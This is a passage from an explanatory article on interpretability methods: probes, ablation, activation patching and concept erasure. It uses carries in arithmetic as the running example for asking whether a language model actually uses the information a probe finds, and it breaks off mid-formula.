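# Ablation as evidence that a model uses what a probe finds in its mathematical reasoning

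## What does a probe show about a model doing mathematics, and what does it leave open?

Ablation means deleting part of a neural network's internal activity while the network runs and measuring how the output changes. Researchers use it to test whether a network relies on information they have found inside it. In language models that do mathematics, this information is usually a digit of one of the numbers, a carry, a running total, or whether the answer the model is about to give is correct. Researchers find it with probes, which are small statistical models trained to predict it from the network's internal activity.

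Probes often succeed, but their success alone does not show that the model works out the carry and then uses it, as a child does in column addition. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat probing as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses, which other methods then have to test.

### Hidden states and probes

A language model receives text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector with information from its token and the tokens before it. The hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, it is usually the residual stream, a running sum to which each layer adds its output.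 An early layer's output therefore stays available until a later layer cancels it.

The open model Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and gives every digit its own token, so the prompt "47+38=" is six tokens long and produces 168 hidden states of several thousand numbers each. The model computes its next token directly from only one of these, the top-layer state at the last token. The other 167 affect that token only if a later layer uses them.

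A linear probe takes one hidden state h, multiplies each of its numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant c. For a yes-or-no quantity such as a carry, it predicts "yes" when

w · h + c > 0.

The weight vector w is the probe direction. A quantity with more than two values needs several such vectors, which together span a probe subspace. To train the probe, researchers run the model on many problems whose carries they know, save the hidden states at one layer and token, and adjust w and c until the probe's predictions fit the known carries. They don't change the model. They then score the probe on problems not used in training, and usually repeat the process at other layers and tokens. *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a study of how language models add, trains probes this way for the correct digit, the digit the model will write, the incoming carry and the raw sum of a column.

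A probe's score means little without a baseline. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) trained probes on hidden states from written-out reasoning. The probes predicted whether a state would make the model answer correctly when transplanted into a run of the same question without written reasoning. Only 17% of the states in one model did, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been right 83% of the time. They therefore reported AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Their probes averaged 0.84 in one model and 0.80 in the other. They also kept all the states from a question in either the training set or the test set, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other.

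A quantity is decodable when a probe predicts it from hidden states better than chance and better than suitable controls. Whether a quantity is decodable therefore depends on the probe as well as the model. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe for the first digit of the answer to a three-digit sum did badly at all 26 layers of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. A probe designed to find digits arranged around a circle recovered the digit from the same states, so a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is missing.

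### A carry that no layer has computed

Successful probes can mislead too, and one small sum is enough to show how. In 47 + 38 the units digits are 7 and 8. They add up to 15, so the answer ends in 5 and a 1 carries over to the tens. Suppose that some layer has copied the two units digits from the question and stores them along two separate axes, and that it holds nothing else about the sum. Write a and b for the digits and u and v for the axes, which are perpendicular and of length one:

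h = a·u + b·v + (everything unrelated to the sum).

A probe with the direction w = u + v and the constant −9.5 has the score a + b − 9.5. For 7 and 8, the score is 5.5, which is positive, so the probe predicts a carry. For 42 + 35, the ones digits are 2 and 5, so the score is −2.5 and the probe predicts no carry. The probe is always right because a + b is at most 9 without a carry and at least 10 with one.

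Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 45 produce a carry (none when a is 0, one when a is 1, and so on up to nine when a is 9), so always guessing "no carry" would score 55%. The probe scores 100%, and a researcher who saw only these two scores might well report that this layer represents the carry.

But no part of the model has computed a carry. The layer holds two copied digits, and the probe adds them and compares the sum with 9.5. A layer that had computed the carry would hold a number that is 0 for sums up to 9 and 1 for sums of 10 or more. In the imagined layer, sums of 9 and 10 are exactly as far apart as sums of 3 and 4. In such a clean case, the probe's raw score would reveal this difference, but its accuracy would not.

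The imagined layer is plausible. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed*, tested four language models and reports that on prompts differing only in their numbers, such as bare additions, an ordinary probe reads both operands with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00. Word problems are harder, because the digit's trace is small compared with everything else that varies. For these, Merin made ten copies of each question that differed in a single digit and trained a probe on the differences between the copies. At the last token of the prompt, this probe read the digit with an average accuracy of 0.79 to 0.88 in three of the models, and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which takes one prompt at a time, scored 0.12 to 0.27 when it had few training questions (guessing gives 0.10). Every token that Merin varied left such a trace, even a colour word in an irrelevant sentence. The hidden states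 therefore contain the inputs to a calculation, and a probe for the result may be computing it from them.

A linear probe can't assemble every result this way. It couldn't reliably tell from the two copied digits whether their sum is odd or even. Even with a separate weight for each value of each digit, its accuracy over the 100 pairs would be at most 75%. If a probe of the hidden state could tell odd from even with nearly 100% accuracy, something in the model must already have combined the digits. Merin tests for this by training the same kind of probe on plain codes for the input digits instead of the hidden state. This probe's accuracy is the "copy ceiling", and only accuracy above it counts as evidence that the model has done something with the inputs. The ceiling for the carry is 100%, so a probe's accuracy on the carry can't provide this evidence.

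Even a probe score above the ceiling would not show that the model had calculated the quantity. In one of Merin's checks, probes could read both the sum and difference of a pair of digits and four random functions of them, all at 0.99 to 1.00. The model had mixed the two digits so thoroughly that a probe could extract almost any function of them.

### What control tasks rule out

The best-known check on probes addresses a different worry, that the probe has memorised the answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, worked with grammar, where probes usually predict a word's part of speech. They built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags, which the word keeps wherever it appears. Since the labels are arbitrary, nothing the language model has learned about grammar can help predict them,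 and the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and on the control task "selectivity".

A linear probe on the hidden states of the language model ELMo got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra non-linear layer got 97.3% of the real tags right, but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its high accuracy on the real tags was weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang suggested thinking of probes as craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material.

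Other researchers have criticised the design of control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task must treat a word like "love" as always a noun or always a verb, so the best solution is pure memorisation and the task hardly resembles language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its own method scored 74.48% on them, although the paper's other tests suggested that the method could learn very little by itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the comparison of accuracies with a measure that also counts the effort needed to extract the labels. These disputes concern how to measure what a hidden state contains, and none of them addresses whether the model uses it.

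For sums, the natural control task gives each of the 100 digit pairs a random binary label. The probe in the 47 + 38 example has only two weights and a constant to adjust, far too few to fit these labels, so it would score well below the 100% it gets on the carry. It would therefore easily pass the control task, and rightly so, since it has memorised nothing. But it computes the carry itself from two digits encoded in the model's activations, and control tasks are not designed to detect that.

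### Information that the task does not need

Even when a quantity really is in the hidden state and the probe isn't computing it itself, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, on data where a given property could not help. They took a large collection of sentence pairs and kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in these pairs, so representing it does not help a network do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample in which tense did vary.

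In one type of network, a probe identified tense correctly 82.8% of the time when the network had been trained on past-tense pairs alone and 82.9% when it had been trained on the mixed sample, where guessing gives 50%. Probes for whether the subject or the object was singular or plural also had similar accuracy under both kinds of training. Ravichander and colleagues kept the relevant words in the probe's training and test data separate, so memorised vocabulary could not explain the result.

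Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense in that network fell to about 63%, still above guessing and still nearly the same for both training sets. They also built an artificial task in which a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" into a random half of the strings. It was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that a network with spare capacity doesn't discard it.

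These were small networks, each trained for one task. A language model learns from text of every kind, including some worked sums, so nobody can ensure that the carry was useless throughout its training. The reason for caution still applies to today's larger models, which have a lot of spare capacity and receive digits with their tokens, much as the small networks received tense with their word vectors.

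Later experiments have found unused information inside a single working model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count squares and rectangles, which it did without error. In its final layers, a probe could read the total from the hidden state of any one object with over 90% accuracy. Yet when they replaced that state with the corresponding one from an image with a different total, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, but the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2. They offer a preliminary explanation that the model has already collected what it needs from the objects by the time the total is easy to read from their hidden states.

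Merin found the same split in Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that asked for the capital of a given city's country. The model never writes the country's name, but it uses the country at the tokens of the city's name, since replacing the country component there with another country's changes the answer. At a later token, a probe reads the country with an accuracy of 0.92 to 1.00 from layer 12 on, but even swapping the whole hidden state there has no effect. A claim that a model "uses" a quantity is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the layer and token.

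Sometimes a probe can find the correct answer in a model's hidden states even though the model doesn't use it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" to nearly all of a set of short logic questions. But probes on its hidden states separated the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from those where it was "no" with an AUROC between 0.92 and 1.00.

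### From reading to deleting

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a probe to an instrument that reads the ripples on a pond to work out which word someone has spelled by throwing block letters into it. The ripples carry the information, but the pond does not use it. Millière and Buckner argue that one has to intervene on a system to find out whether it uses the information it carries. On the account of causation they draw on, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else stays fixed.

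A model functionally uses a representation if its output depends on that representation during normal computation. Researchers look for two kinds of evidence of this, necessity and sufficiency. A representation is necessary if the model fails without it. If the carry in 47 + 38 is necessary at some layer, a model that loses it there can no longer determine whether the tens digit should be 7 or 8. A representation is sufficient, as the term is used here, if changing it alone changes the answer as predicted. For example, switching the carry from 1 to 0 should change only the tens digit, turning 85 into 75. Barez and colleagues associate necessity with ablation and sufficiency with patching, which replaces part of a hidden state with the same part taken from another input.

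A probe can decode a carry at every layer of a model even when interventions on the carry don't reliably change the answer. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) probed two versions of the open model Olmo-3-7B as they added numbers of up to six digits, and could decode incoming and outgoing carries at every layer. Pushing the hidden state along the probe direction failed to change the carry correctly. Dalton then tried a method that learns which part of the hidden state to swap between two problems, using 64 pairs in which a changed carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. The swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases in one version and 12.5% in the other. Plain patching of the eight tokens before the relevant step never produced it. Dalton does not conclude that the model ignores the carry, because the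 swaps may have been in the wrong place, or the model may spread the carry over parts of the state that these methods miss.

Ablation goes after necessity. The version that starts from a probe, which Barez and colleagues discuss under the name amnesic probing, rests on an inference that papers seldom write out:

1. A probe can read the quantity from the hidden state.
2. The deletion removes that quantity and little else.
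3. After the deletion, the model gets more answers wrong.
4. So the model was using the quantity.

Each premise can fail. A probe may read the quantity perfectly even when the state contains only the operands needed to compute it, as with the two copied digits. The deletion then damages those operands. When the state does contain the quantity, the deletion may miss copies the model holds along other directions, or it may remove neighbouring information too. Barez and colleagues warn of both problems.

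An ablation may produce more wrong answers only because the later layers receive a state unlike any in training. Deleting a random direction might then do as much harm. Accuracy may also stay the same even if the model uses the quantity, because a spare copy or another route may make up for the loss. Ravichander and colleagues would conclude from unchanged accuracy only that the model does not need the property, which is a weaker claim than that it does not use it.

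## How is a probed direction deleted or replaced in a running model?

The deletion itself takes one line of arithmetic, but researchers have to decide what to put in place of the deleted part, where in the model to make the change and how to score the result. Each of these decisions can alter the finding. For a carry, the whole experiment runs as follows:

1. Train a probe for the carry on hidden states from one layer and token. Divide its weight vector by its length, which gives a direction w of length one.
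2. Run the model on a new sum and pause it once it has computed the hidden state h at that layer and token.
3. Replace h with an altered state h′.
4. Let the later layers run on h′ as they normally would, and record the answer.
5. Repeat this for many sums and compare the answers with those of the unaltered model.

The model's weights stay the same throughout, and the change disappears when the run ends.

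### Setting the component to zero or to its average

Take a hidden state of only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and a probe with the weights (3, 4). The weight vector has length 5, so w = (0.6, 0.8). The component of h along w is

w · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Zero ablation subtracts this component:

h′ = h − (w · h)w = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6).

The altered state has a component of 0 along w. The same would be true for any starting state, so the probe now gives every sum the same score. Dividing by the length matters because using the raw weights (3, 4) in the formula would give (−28, −39), which is a huge change to the state and doesn't remove the component.

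Mean ablation sets the component to its average m over many inputs:

h′ = h − (w · h − m)w.

If m is 1.5, the formula subtracts only 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) and gives (1.7, 0.6). Both versions leave the part perpendicular to w unchanged.

Zero ablation is easier than mean ablation, but it can give the layer values that no real input produces. In the imagined layer that holds only the units digits of 47 + 38, the probe direction points along the sum of the two digits. Zero ablation makes the stored digits add up to 0 and preserves their difference, so 7 and 8 become −0.5 and 0.5, which are not digits. Mean ablation makes them add up to 9, the average total over all 100 pairs of digits, so 7 and 8 become 4 and 5, which a real sum could contain.

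Real models have the same problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for them. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) warns that a highly unusual zero can itself act as a strong signal, whereas the average is the best general guess when the true value is missing. Zero ablation can also shrink the hidden state. Layers usually rescale the state to a standard size before using it, so what remains then counts for more. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) deleted the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and found that zero ablation changed the length of the residual stream more than the alternatives did, though not for every head.

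In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to their averages did significantly more damage than setting them to zero. A result that holds under both methods is therefore safer than one that holds under only one.

Mean ablation also requires choosing which inputs to average over. It deletes what varies across those inputs and keeps what is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. An average over additions keeps whatever marks the problem as an addition, while an average over encyclopaedia articles may not. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) used 20,000 examples and took a separate average for each token position. With separate averages, if only one prompt is long enough to reach the last position, the average there is that prompt's own value, so the ablation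 deletes nothing at that position.

### Deleting several directions at once

A probe for a digit has ten weight vectors, one for each possible value. Only the differences between their scores affect the prediction, so at most nine independent directions matter. Deleting these directions one after another doesn't remove them all unless they are perpendicular. Starting again from (2, 1), deleting the direction (1, 0) gives (0, 1). Deleting (0.6, 0.8) from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which again has a component along the first direction, −0.48.

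The remedy is to find perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace and make them the columns of a matrix P. Then PPᵀh is the part of h inside the subspace, and

h′ = (I − PPᵀ)h

removes all of it in one step, where I is the identity matrix. In the two-number example, the two directions span the whole plane, so the correct result is (0, 0). The mean version adds back PPᵀμ, where μ is the average hidden state. Researchers use the same formula for erasure, which may need dozens or hundreds of directions.

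### Patching in a value from another problem

Even an average can be a value the model never produces. If a layer stores the carry as 0 or 1, the carry's average over all pairs of digits is 0.45. Researchers can avoid this by taking the replacement from a real run on another input, called the donor. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of how models compensate for deleted parts, describes replacement with values from randomly drawn inputs as probably the most principled form of ablation.

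Patching usually involves a donor that researchers have picked for a particular difference. If d is the donor's hidden state at the same layer and token, the patched state is

h′ = h − (w · h − w · d)w.

If the donor state is d = (−1, 2), its component along the probed direction is 1, and replacing the component changes h = (2, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). For a subspace, the formula is h′ = h − PPᵀ(h − d). Researchers can also replace the whole state with the donor's, so that h′ = d.

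What a patch can show depends on the donor prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations, because patching between two well-matched prompts isolates one difference, whereas deletion affects everything the model uses the deleted part for. For 47 + 38 = 85, a useful donor is 47 + 32 = 79, which has the same tens digits but no carry. If the patch transfers only the carry, the model should answer 75, which is not the answer to either problem. If it answers 79, the patch has transferred more than the carry.

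A value copied from a donor state is ordinary in that state but may not be in the new one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves this for a simple case in which all natural states lie within a circle. For example, if the circle has radius 5 and is centred at (0, 0), copying the first number of the state (5, 0) into the state (0, 5) gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre.

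Deletion usually tests necessity and patching usually tests sufficiency, but patching can test either, depending on which run receives the patch. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two kinds of patching. Copying a wrong value into a run that works shows what the model needs, while copying a right value into a run that fails shows what is enough to restore the answer.

Restoring a value in a failing run and corrupting it in a working run can give conflicting evidence about whether the model uses that value. Suppose the carry and the tens digits are both wrong in the failing run. Restoring only the carry won't correct the answer, even though corrupting the carry in the working run would make the answer wrong. Now suppose the model holds two copies of the carry, and either one is enough to produce the right answer. Corrupting one copy in the working run doesn't change the answer, but restoring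 one in the failing run corrects it.

Barez and colleagues define a stricter sufficiency score, computed by keeping the component under study and replacing everything outside it with reference values. A patch that turns 85 into 75 would not be enough to pass this test, because the rest of the model still supplies the digits.

Researchers can also add a fixed step along w without using a donor. Dalton tried to switch a carry this way on 73 addition problems, but failed. The step along the carry's probe direction favoured the answer with the switched carry no more than steps of the same length in three random perpendicular directions did.

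### Which layer and which tokens

The effect of a patch can nearly vanish from one layer to the next. Merin had Qwen2.5-7B add or subtract two digits and then combine the result with a third, without writing any steps. Replacing the whole state at one digit's token produced the predicted answer in 70% of problem pairs after layer 22, but in only 2% after layer 23. For the other digit, the figures were 40% and 1%. By layer 23 the model had apparently already copied the relevant information from those tokens, and a patch at the token just before the answer now carried over the donor problem's answer in 76% to 95% of pairs whose answers differed.

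The layer where deleting a direction does the most damage can differ from the layer where the probe is most accurate. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, fine-tuned small language models to track how many brackets were open in a string. In Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7, where accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. In the 24-layer Mamba-130M, which is not a transformer, the probe was most accurate at layer 23, but deleting its direction there lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, compared with 46 points at layer 19. The size of the drop varied by about 20 points between training runs, so the layer where the drop is largest is more informative than its size.

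Sometimes several layers tie for the highest probe accuracy. In a four-layer Mamba model, Jiang's probe was perfect at more than one layer, so small differences between training runs decided which layer counted as best. Deletion at one of these layers reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14%, but deletion at the next layer had no effect. Jiang therefore fixed a rule in advance and took the earliest layer within half a point of the highest probe accuracy.

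Patching near the end of the network shows little about where the model computed its answer, because the patched state already contains the results of almost everything the earlier layers have done. In Mamba-130M, Jiang replaced the state that the model uses to produce its answer. Replacing it at the last layer always restored the full effect, because only the output step remained. Replacing it one layer earlier still restored 97.5% of the effect when the task was to say whether a string contained an odd number of ones.

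Deleting a direction at a single token may leave most of its influence intact, since the model may already have copied it to other tokens. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) studied how a model's answer to one yes-or-no question shifts its answer to the next. Armstrong found a direction that carried this influence and used mean ablation to delete it. Deleting it at the first answer's token in one layer left between 16% and 88% of the influence, depending on the model. Deleting it at every token across a band of layers left at most 15%.

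A wider deletion can also do more unrelated damage. Armstrong measured this with perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. In Gemma-2-27B, deletion at every token multiplied perplexity by 15.4. Deletion at every token except the first multiplied it by only 1.10 and still removed the influence. Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first token regardless of the text, and store very large values there. An arithmetic experiment that included this token in the deletion could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to carries.

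### Two errors that produce no warning

Researchers often standardise hidden states before they train a probe. They subtract each number's average and divide by its standard deviation σ, so that large numbers don't dominate. The probe's weights then apply to the standardised numbers, while the model continues to work with the original ones. To delete the right direction, each weight has to be divided by the standard deviation of its number:

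w_original = w_standardised ÷ σ, number by number.

Suppose the two numbers in the example have standard deviations of 1 and 2, and the probe's standardised weights are (3, 8). Dividing each weight by the matching standard deviation gives the correct weights for the original state, (3, 4), which normalise to the earlier w = (0.6, 0.8). If a researcher forgets this conversion and deletes the direction of (3, 8), the state (2, 1) becomes about (1.42, −0.53). Its component along the correct direction is then 0.43 instead of 0, and it still varies from one input to another. The program raises no error, and the researcher reports the effect of deleting the wrong direction.

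Even the correct conversion can produce a direction that contains almost none of the state's variation, because dividing by a small standard deviation gives a large weight to a number that hardly changes. Jiang checks for this by comparing the variation along the probe direction with that along random directions, and does not interpret a single-direction deletion if the ratio is below three. For Mamba-130M on the odd-or-even task, the ratio averaged 1.0. The deletion lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, which Jiang treats as uninformative because there was so little variation to delete.

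The other error is to train the probe on one version of the model's state and delete the direction from another. This can happen because software libraries do not always return the state a researcher expects. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the running total, which doesn't yet include that output, so anyone who saves only the running total gets the state from one block earlier. Jiang found that the discrepancy was 31% of the state's size in the middle of the network and over 90% at either end. For Pythia, the standard software returns the last layer's state after a final rescaling, whereas a deletion normally acts before it. Jiang therefore had to abandon one comparison at that layer, and now uses the same code to read and change states.

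Armstrong's experiments include a check that would expose many such mistakes. Two conversations were identical up to the first answer, which was "Yes" in one and "No" in the other. Replacing that token's vector before the first layer with the vector from the other conversation should turn one run into the other and reproduce the whole difference in the next answer. The replacement reproduced between 99.6% and 101.1% of that difference. For addition, two prompts that differ in one digit would serve the same purpose.

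### Running the later layers or going straight to the output

Some experiments leave out the fourth step. They alter a hidden state and send it directly to the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a score for each possible next token. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) did this with a one-layer transformer trained on strings that interleave several kinds of bracket. At each position, the model had to predict which brackets could come next. Doing so perfectly requires tracking how many brackets of each kind are open.

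Singh trained a probe for each of these counts and took the main direction of its weight matrix. The experiment then deleted a fraction α of the component along that direction,

h′ = h − α(w · h)w,

with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. The share of strings that the model got right from beginning to end fell to nearly zero, while deleting random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell much less. The strings had up to 50 symbols, and a model that is right 90% of the time at each position would complete only about 0.5% of 50-symbol strings without an error, if its errors were independent. Near-total collapse on whole strings is therefore compatible with modest damage at each position.

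If r is the output layer's weight vector for some bracket, full deletion changes that bracket's raw score by exactly −(w · h)(r · w). The experiment therefore measures how strongly the output layer depends on the probe direction. Singh concludes that the count is causally necessary for the model's performance, but the evidence supports this only for the final step from the hidden state to the prediction. It doesn't show how the transformer layer computes the count or whether that layer uses the count for anything else. Singh leaves interventions in the middle of the network to future work.

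In a one-layer model, applying the output weights directly to the edited state makes little difference, because no later layer would have processed that state. In a deep model, skipping the later layers can hide the deletion's effect entirely. Suppose layer 10 represents the carry for 47 + 38 along a direction perpendicular to the output weights for "7" and "8". Deleting that direction doesn't directly change either digit's score. But if layer 15 uses the carry to choose between the two digits, the deletion could change the answer from 85 to 75 when the later layers run.

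Barez and colleagues describe a further problem when they discuss the logit lens, which applies the output layer to intermediate states to see which tokens score highest. This method assumes that intermediate states are already in the format the output layer was trained on, which is often false.

### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of problems the model gets right. How large a drop in accuracy looks depends on the baseline. Suppose a model classifies sums as odd or even with 98% accuracy, and a deletion reduces this to 50%, the accuracy of guessing. Barez and colleagues' necessity score, one minus the ratio of the new accuracy to the original, is 0.49. Jiang divides the drop by the difference between the original accuracy and chance, which gives 1.00, a total loss of above-chance accuracy. Jiang's version is easier to interpret for questions with few possible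 answers.

Accuracy also misses changes too small to alter the chosen answer. Before choosing a token, the model gives each candidate a raw score called a logit. Suppose that for the tens digit of 47 + 38, "8" has a logit of 12 and "7" has 9. A deletion lowers the logit of "8" to 10.5 and raises that of "7" to 10. The model still writes 8, so accuracy is unchanged, but the lead of "8" over "7" has shrunk from 3 to 0.5. The change in the correct answer's logit, −1.5 here, shows part of this but can mislead by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit would change it without affecting the model's output.

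For this reason, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, the correct answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer it to probability, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They warn that a patch into a failing run can look like a partial repair when it only damages the model, because such a run usually favours the wrong answer and the damage can lower that answer's logit. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

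The share of answers that flip counts every problem on which the model's answer changes, including changes from wrong to right. If a deletion makes ten correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same although at least twenty answers have flipped. In a patching experiment, the share that flip to the predicted answer is more informative. If a patch is meant to change a carry, turning 85 into 75 is the expected effect, while turning it into 31 shows only that the patch disrupted the calculation.

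## Does deleting the probe's direction remove the information?

Deleting the probe's direction usually doesn't remove the information. Jiang deleted the probe direction in 60 small networks and then trained a new probe on the altered hidden states. In 58 of them, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's. Without this refit check, researchers have to assume that the deletion removed the information when they interpret a change in the model's accuracy.

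### The refit check on three tasks

Each network read a string of symbols and had to update its answer after every symbol. Jiang used three tasks:

- **Parity:** the symbols are 0s and 1s, and the answer is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Permutations:** each symbol stands for a move that swaps two of three objects or rotates all three, and the answer is which of the six possible orders the objects are now in.
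- **Brackets:** the answer is the number of brackets currently open, from 0 to 10.

For each task, Jiang trained a transformer, two versions of Mamba and two older recurrent networks, the LSTM and the GRU. All had four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. Jiang trained each design four times per task, which gave the 60 networks.

In the transformer trained on brackets, the first-layer probe scored 1.000 before the deletion and the new probe scored 1.000 after it. In Mamba trained on parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. The two exceptions among the 60 were also Mamba networks trained on parity, and only one of them differed substantially. New probes still succeeded when Jiang deleted the whole probe subspace. That subspace has five dimensions for permutations and ten for brackets but only one for parity, so for parity this is the same as the single-direction test.

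Deleting one direction removed close to a third of the networks' own accuracy on brackets, but only 0 to 4.9% of their above-chance accuracy on parity and permutations. Many researchers would take such small losses as a sign that the networks barely used the quantity. The low figures are uncertain, because an appendix to the same paper gives losses on parity of about 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer. Jiang's main point holds either way. The quantity was still in the hidden state after the deletion, so the size of the loss does not show whether the network needed it.

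### A quantity stored twice

Jiang explains the result with a hidden state of two equal numbers, h = (y, y), where y is 0 or 1. Suppose the probe uses only the first number, so that w = (1, 0). Deleting this direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe reads y from the second number. Although the state still contains y, the model fails if its later layers use the first number, and its accuracy doesn't change if they use the second.

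A different single direction would have removed y completely. With w = (1, 1)/√2, the component of h along w is 2y/√2, and

h′ = (y, y) − (2y/√2) × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0).

Probe training might well find this direction. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, as Jiang did, and the penalty is smallest when the weight is split equally between two identical numbers. If the copies were exact, deleting the direction found by Jiang's type of probe would therefore have erased y at the first attempt. Duplication alone can't explain why the new probes succeeded, so the probe's direction must also have differed from the direction in which y shifts the state.

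### Why probe weights differ from class means

A probe's weights can point away from that direction because they also have to cancel out whatever else is in the state. Suppose a layer's first number is 2 with a carry and 0 without one, plus an unrelated amount n, which is −1, 0 or 1 equally often. The second number is n alone:

h = (2y + n, n).

The first number is ambiguous because it can be 1 with or without a carry. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly 2y, so a probe with the weights (1, −1) is always right. The weight of −1 is there only to cancel n.

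The class means are the average states with and without a carry, here (2, 0) and (0, 0). They differ only in the first number, so their difference points along (1, 0). Deleting this direction has a very different effect from deleting the probe's:

| | Original states | After deleting (1, −1) | After deleting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | (−1, −1), (0, 0), (1, 1) | (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1) |
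| Carry | (1, −1), (2, 0), (3, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) | (0, −1), (0, 0), (0, 1) |

After the probe's direction is deleted, the carry states still lie further along the diagonal on average, and a new probe can classify four of the six states correctly. Deleting the difference of class means makes the two groups identical.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, describe another reason for the mismatch. A support vector machine, a common type of linear probe, finds the widest gap between two groups. Its weights depend only on the points at the facing edges of the groups, not on where most of the points lie. Deleting its direction guarantees that no linear probe will be perfect afterwards, but probes may still score well above chance.

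For a two-valued quantity, deleting the difference of class means removes all the information a linear probe could use. The two means differ only along that direction, so deleting it makes them equal. Any linear probe, with weights w and offset c, then has the same average score in both groups, w · m + c, where m is the shared mean. *LEACE* (2023) proves that such a probe can't do better than giving every state the same score. The proof covers every convex loss, a family of error measures that includes the one normally used to train such probes. With a convex loss, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score, so giving every state that average score does at least as well as the probe. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat a constant score, the class means must be equal.

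This guarantee covers the training loss but not every way of scoring a probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC when the group means are equal. For example, suppose one number in the state is always 0 without a carry, and with a carry it is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 the rest. Both groups average 0, yet the rule "carry if the number is below −0.5" is right for every state without a carry and for two-thirds of those with one. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn of the same weakness, noting that a few extreme points can pull a group's mean away from most of the group. A refit check is therefore worth running even after an erasure that comes with a proof.

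### Three methods of erasure

Iterative nullspace projection, the method Jiang used, comes from *Null It Out* (2020). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the quantity on saved hidden states.
2. Delete the probe's direction from all of them.
3. Train a new probe on the result and delete its direction as well.
4. Repeat until no new probe beats chance, or until the number of directions reaches a fixed limit.
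5. Delete all the collected directions at once in the running model.

*Null It Out* already stated that deleting one classifier's direction is not enough to remove the information, because several directions can each capture part of the same relationship. Jiang's refit result confirms this. It is useful because it shows how often the problem arises in networks that track a changing state and measures the problem's effect on an ablation.

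Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, deletes the directions that separate the class means. It deletes one direction for a quantity with two values and n − 1 for a quantity with n values. They compared it with nullspace projection on word vectors for 7,500 words with male associations and 7,500 with female ones. A single mean projection reduced a linear probe's accuracy to 50.6%, while nullspace projection took 14 rounds to reach 50.5%.

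LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, also makes the class means equal, but it changes the hidden states as little as possible on average. Its formula is

h′ = h − W⁺QW(h − μ),

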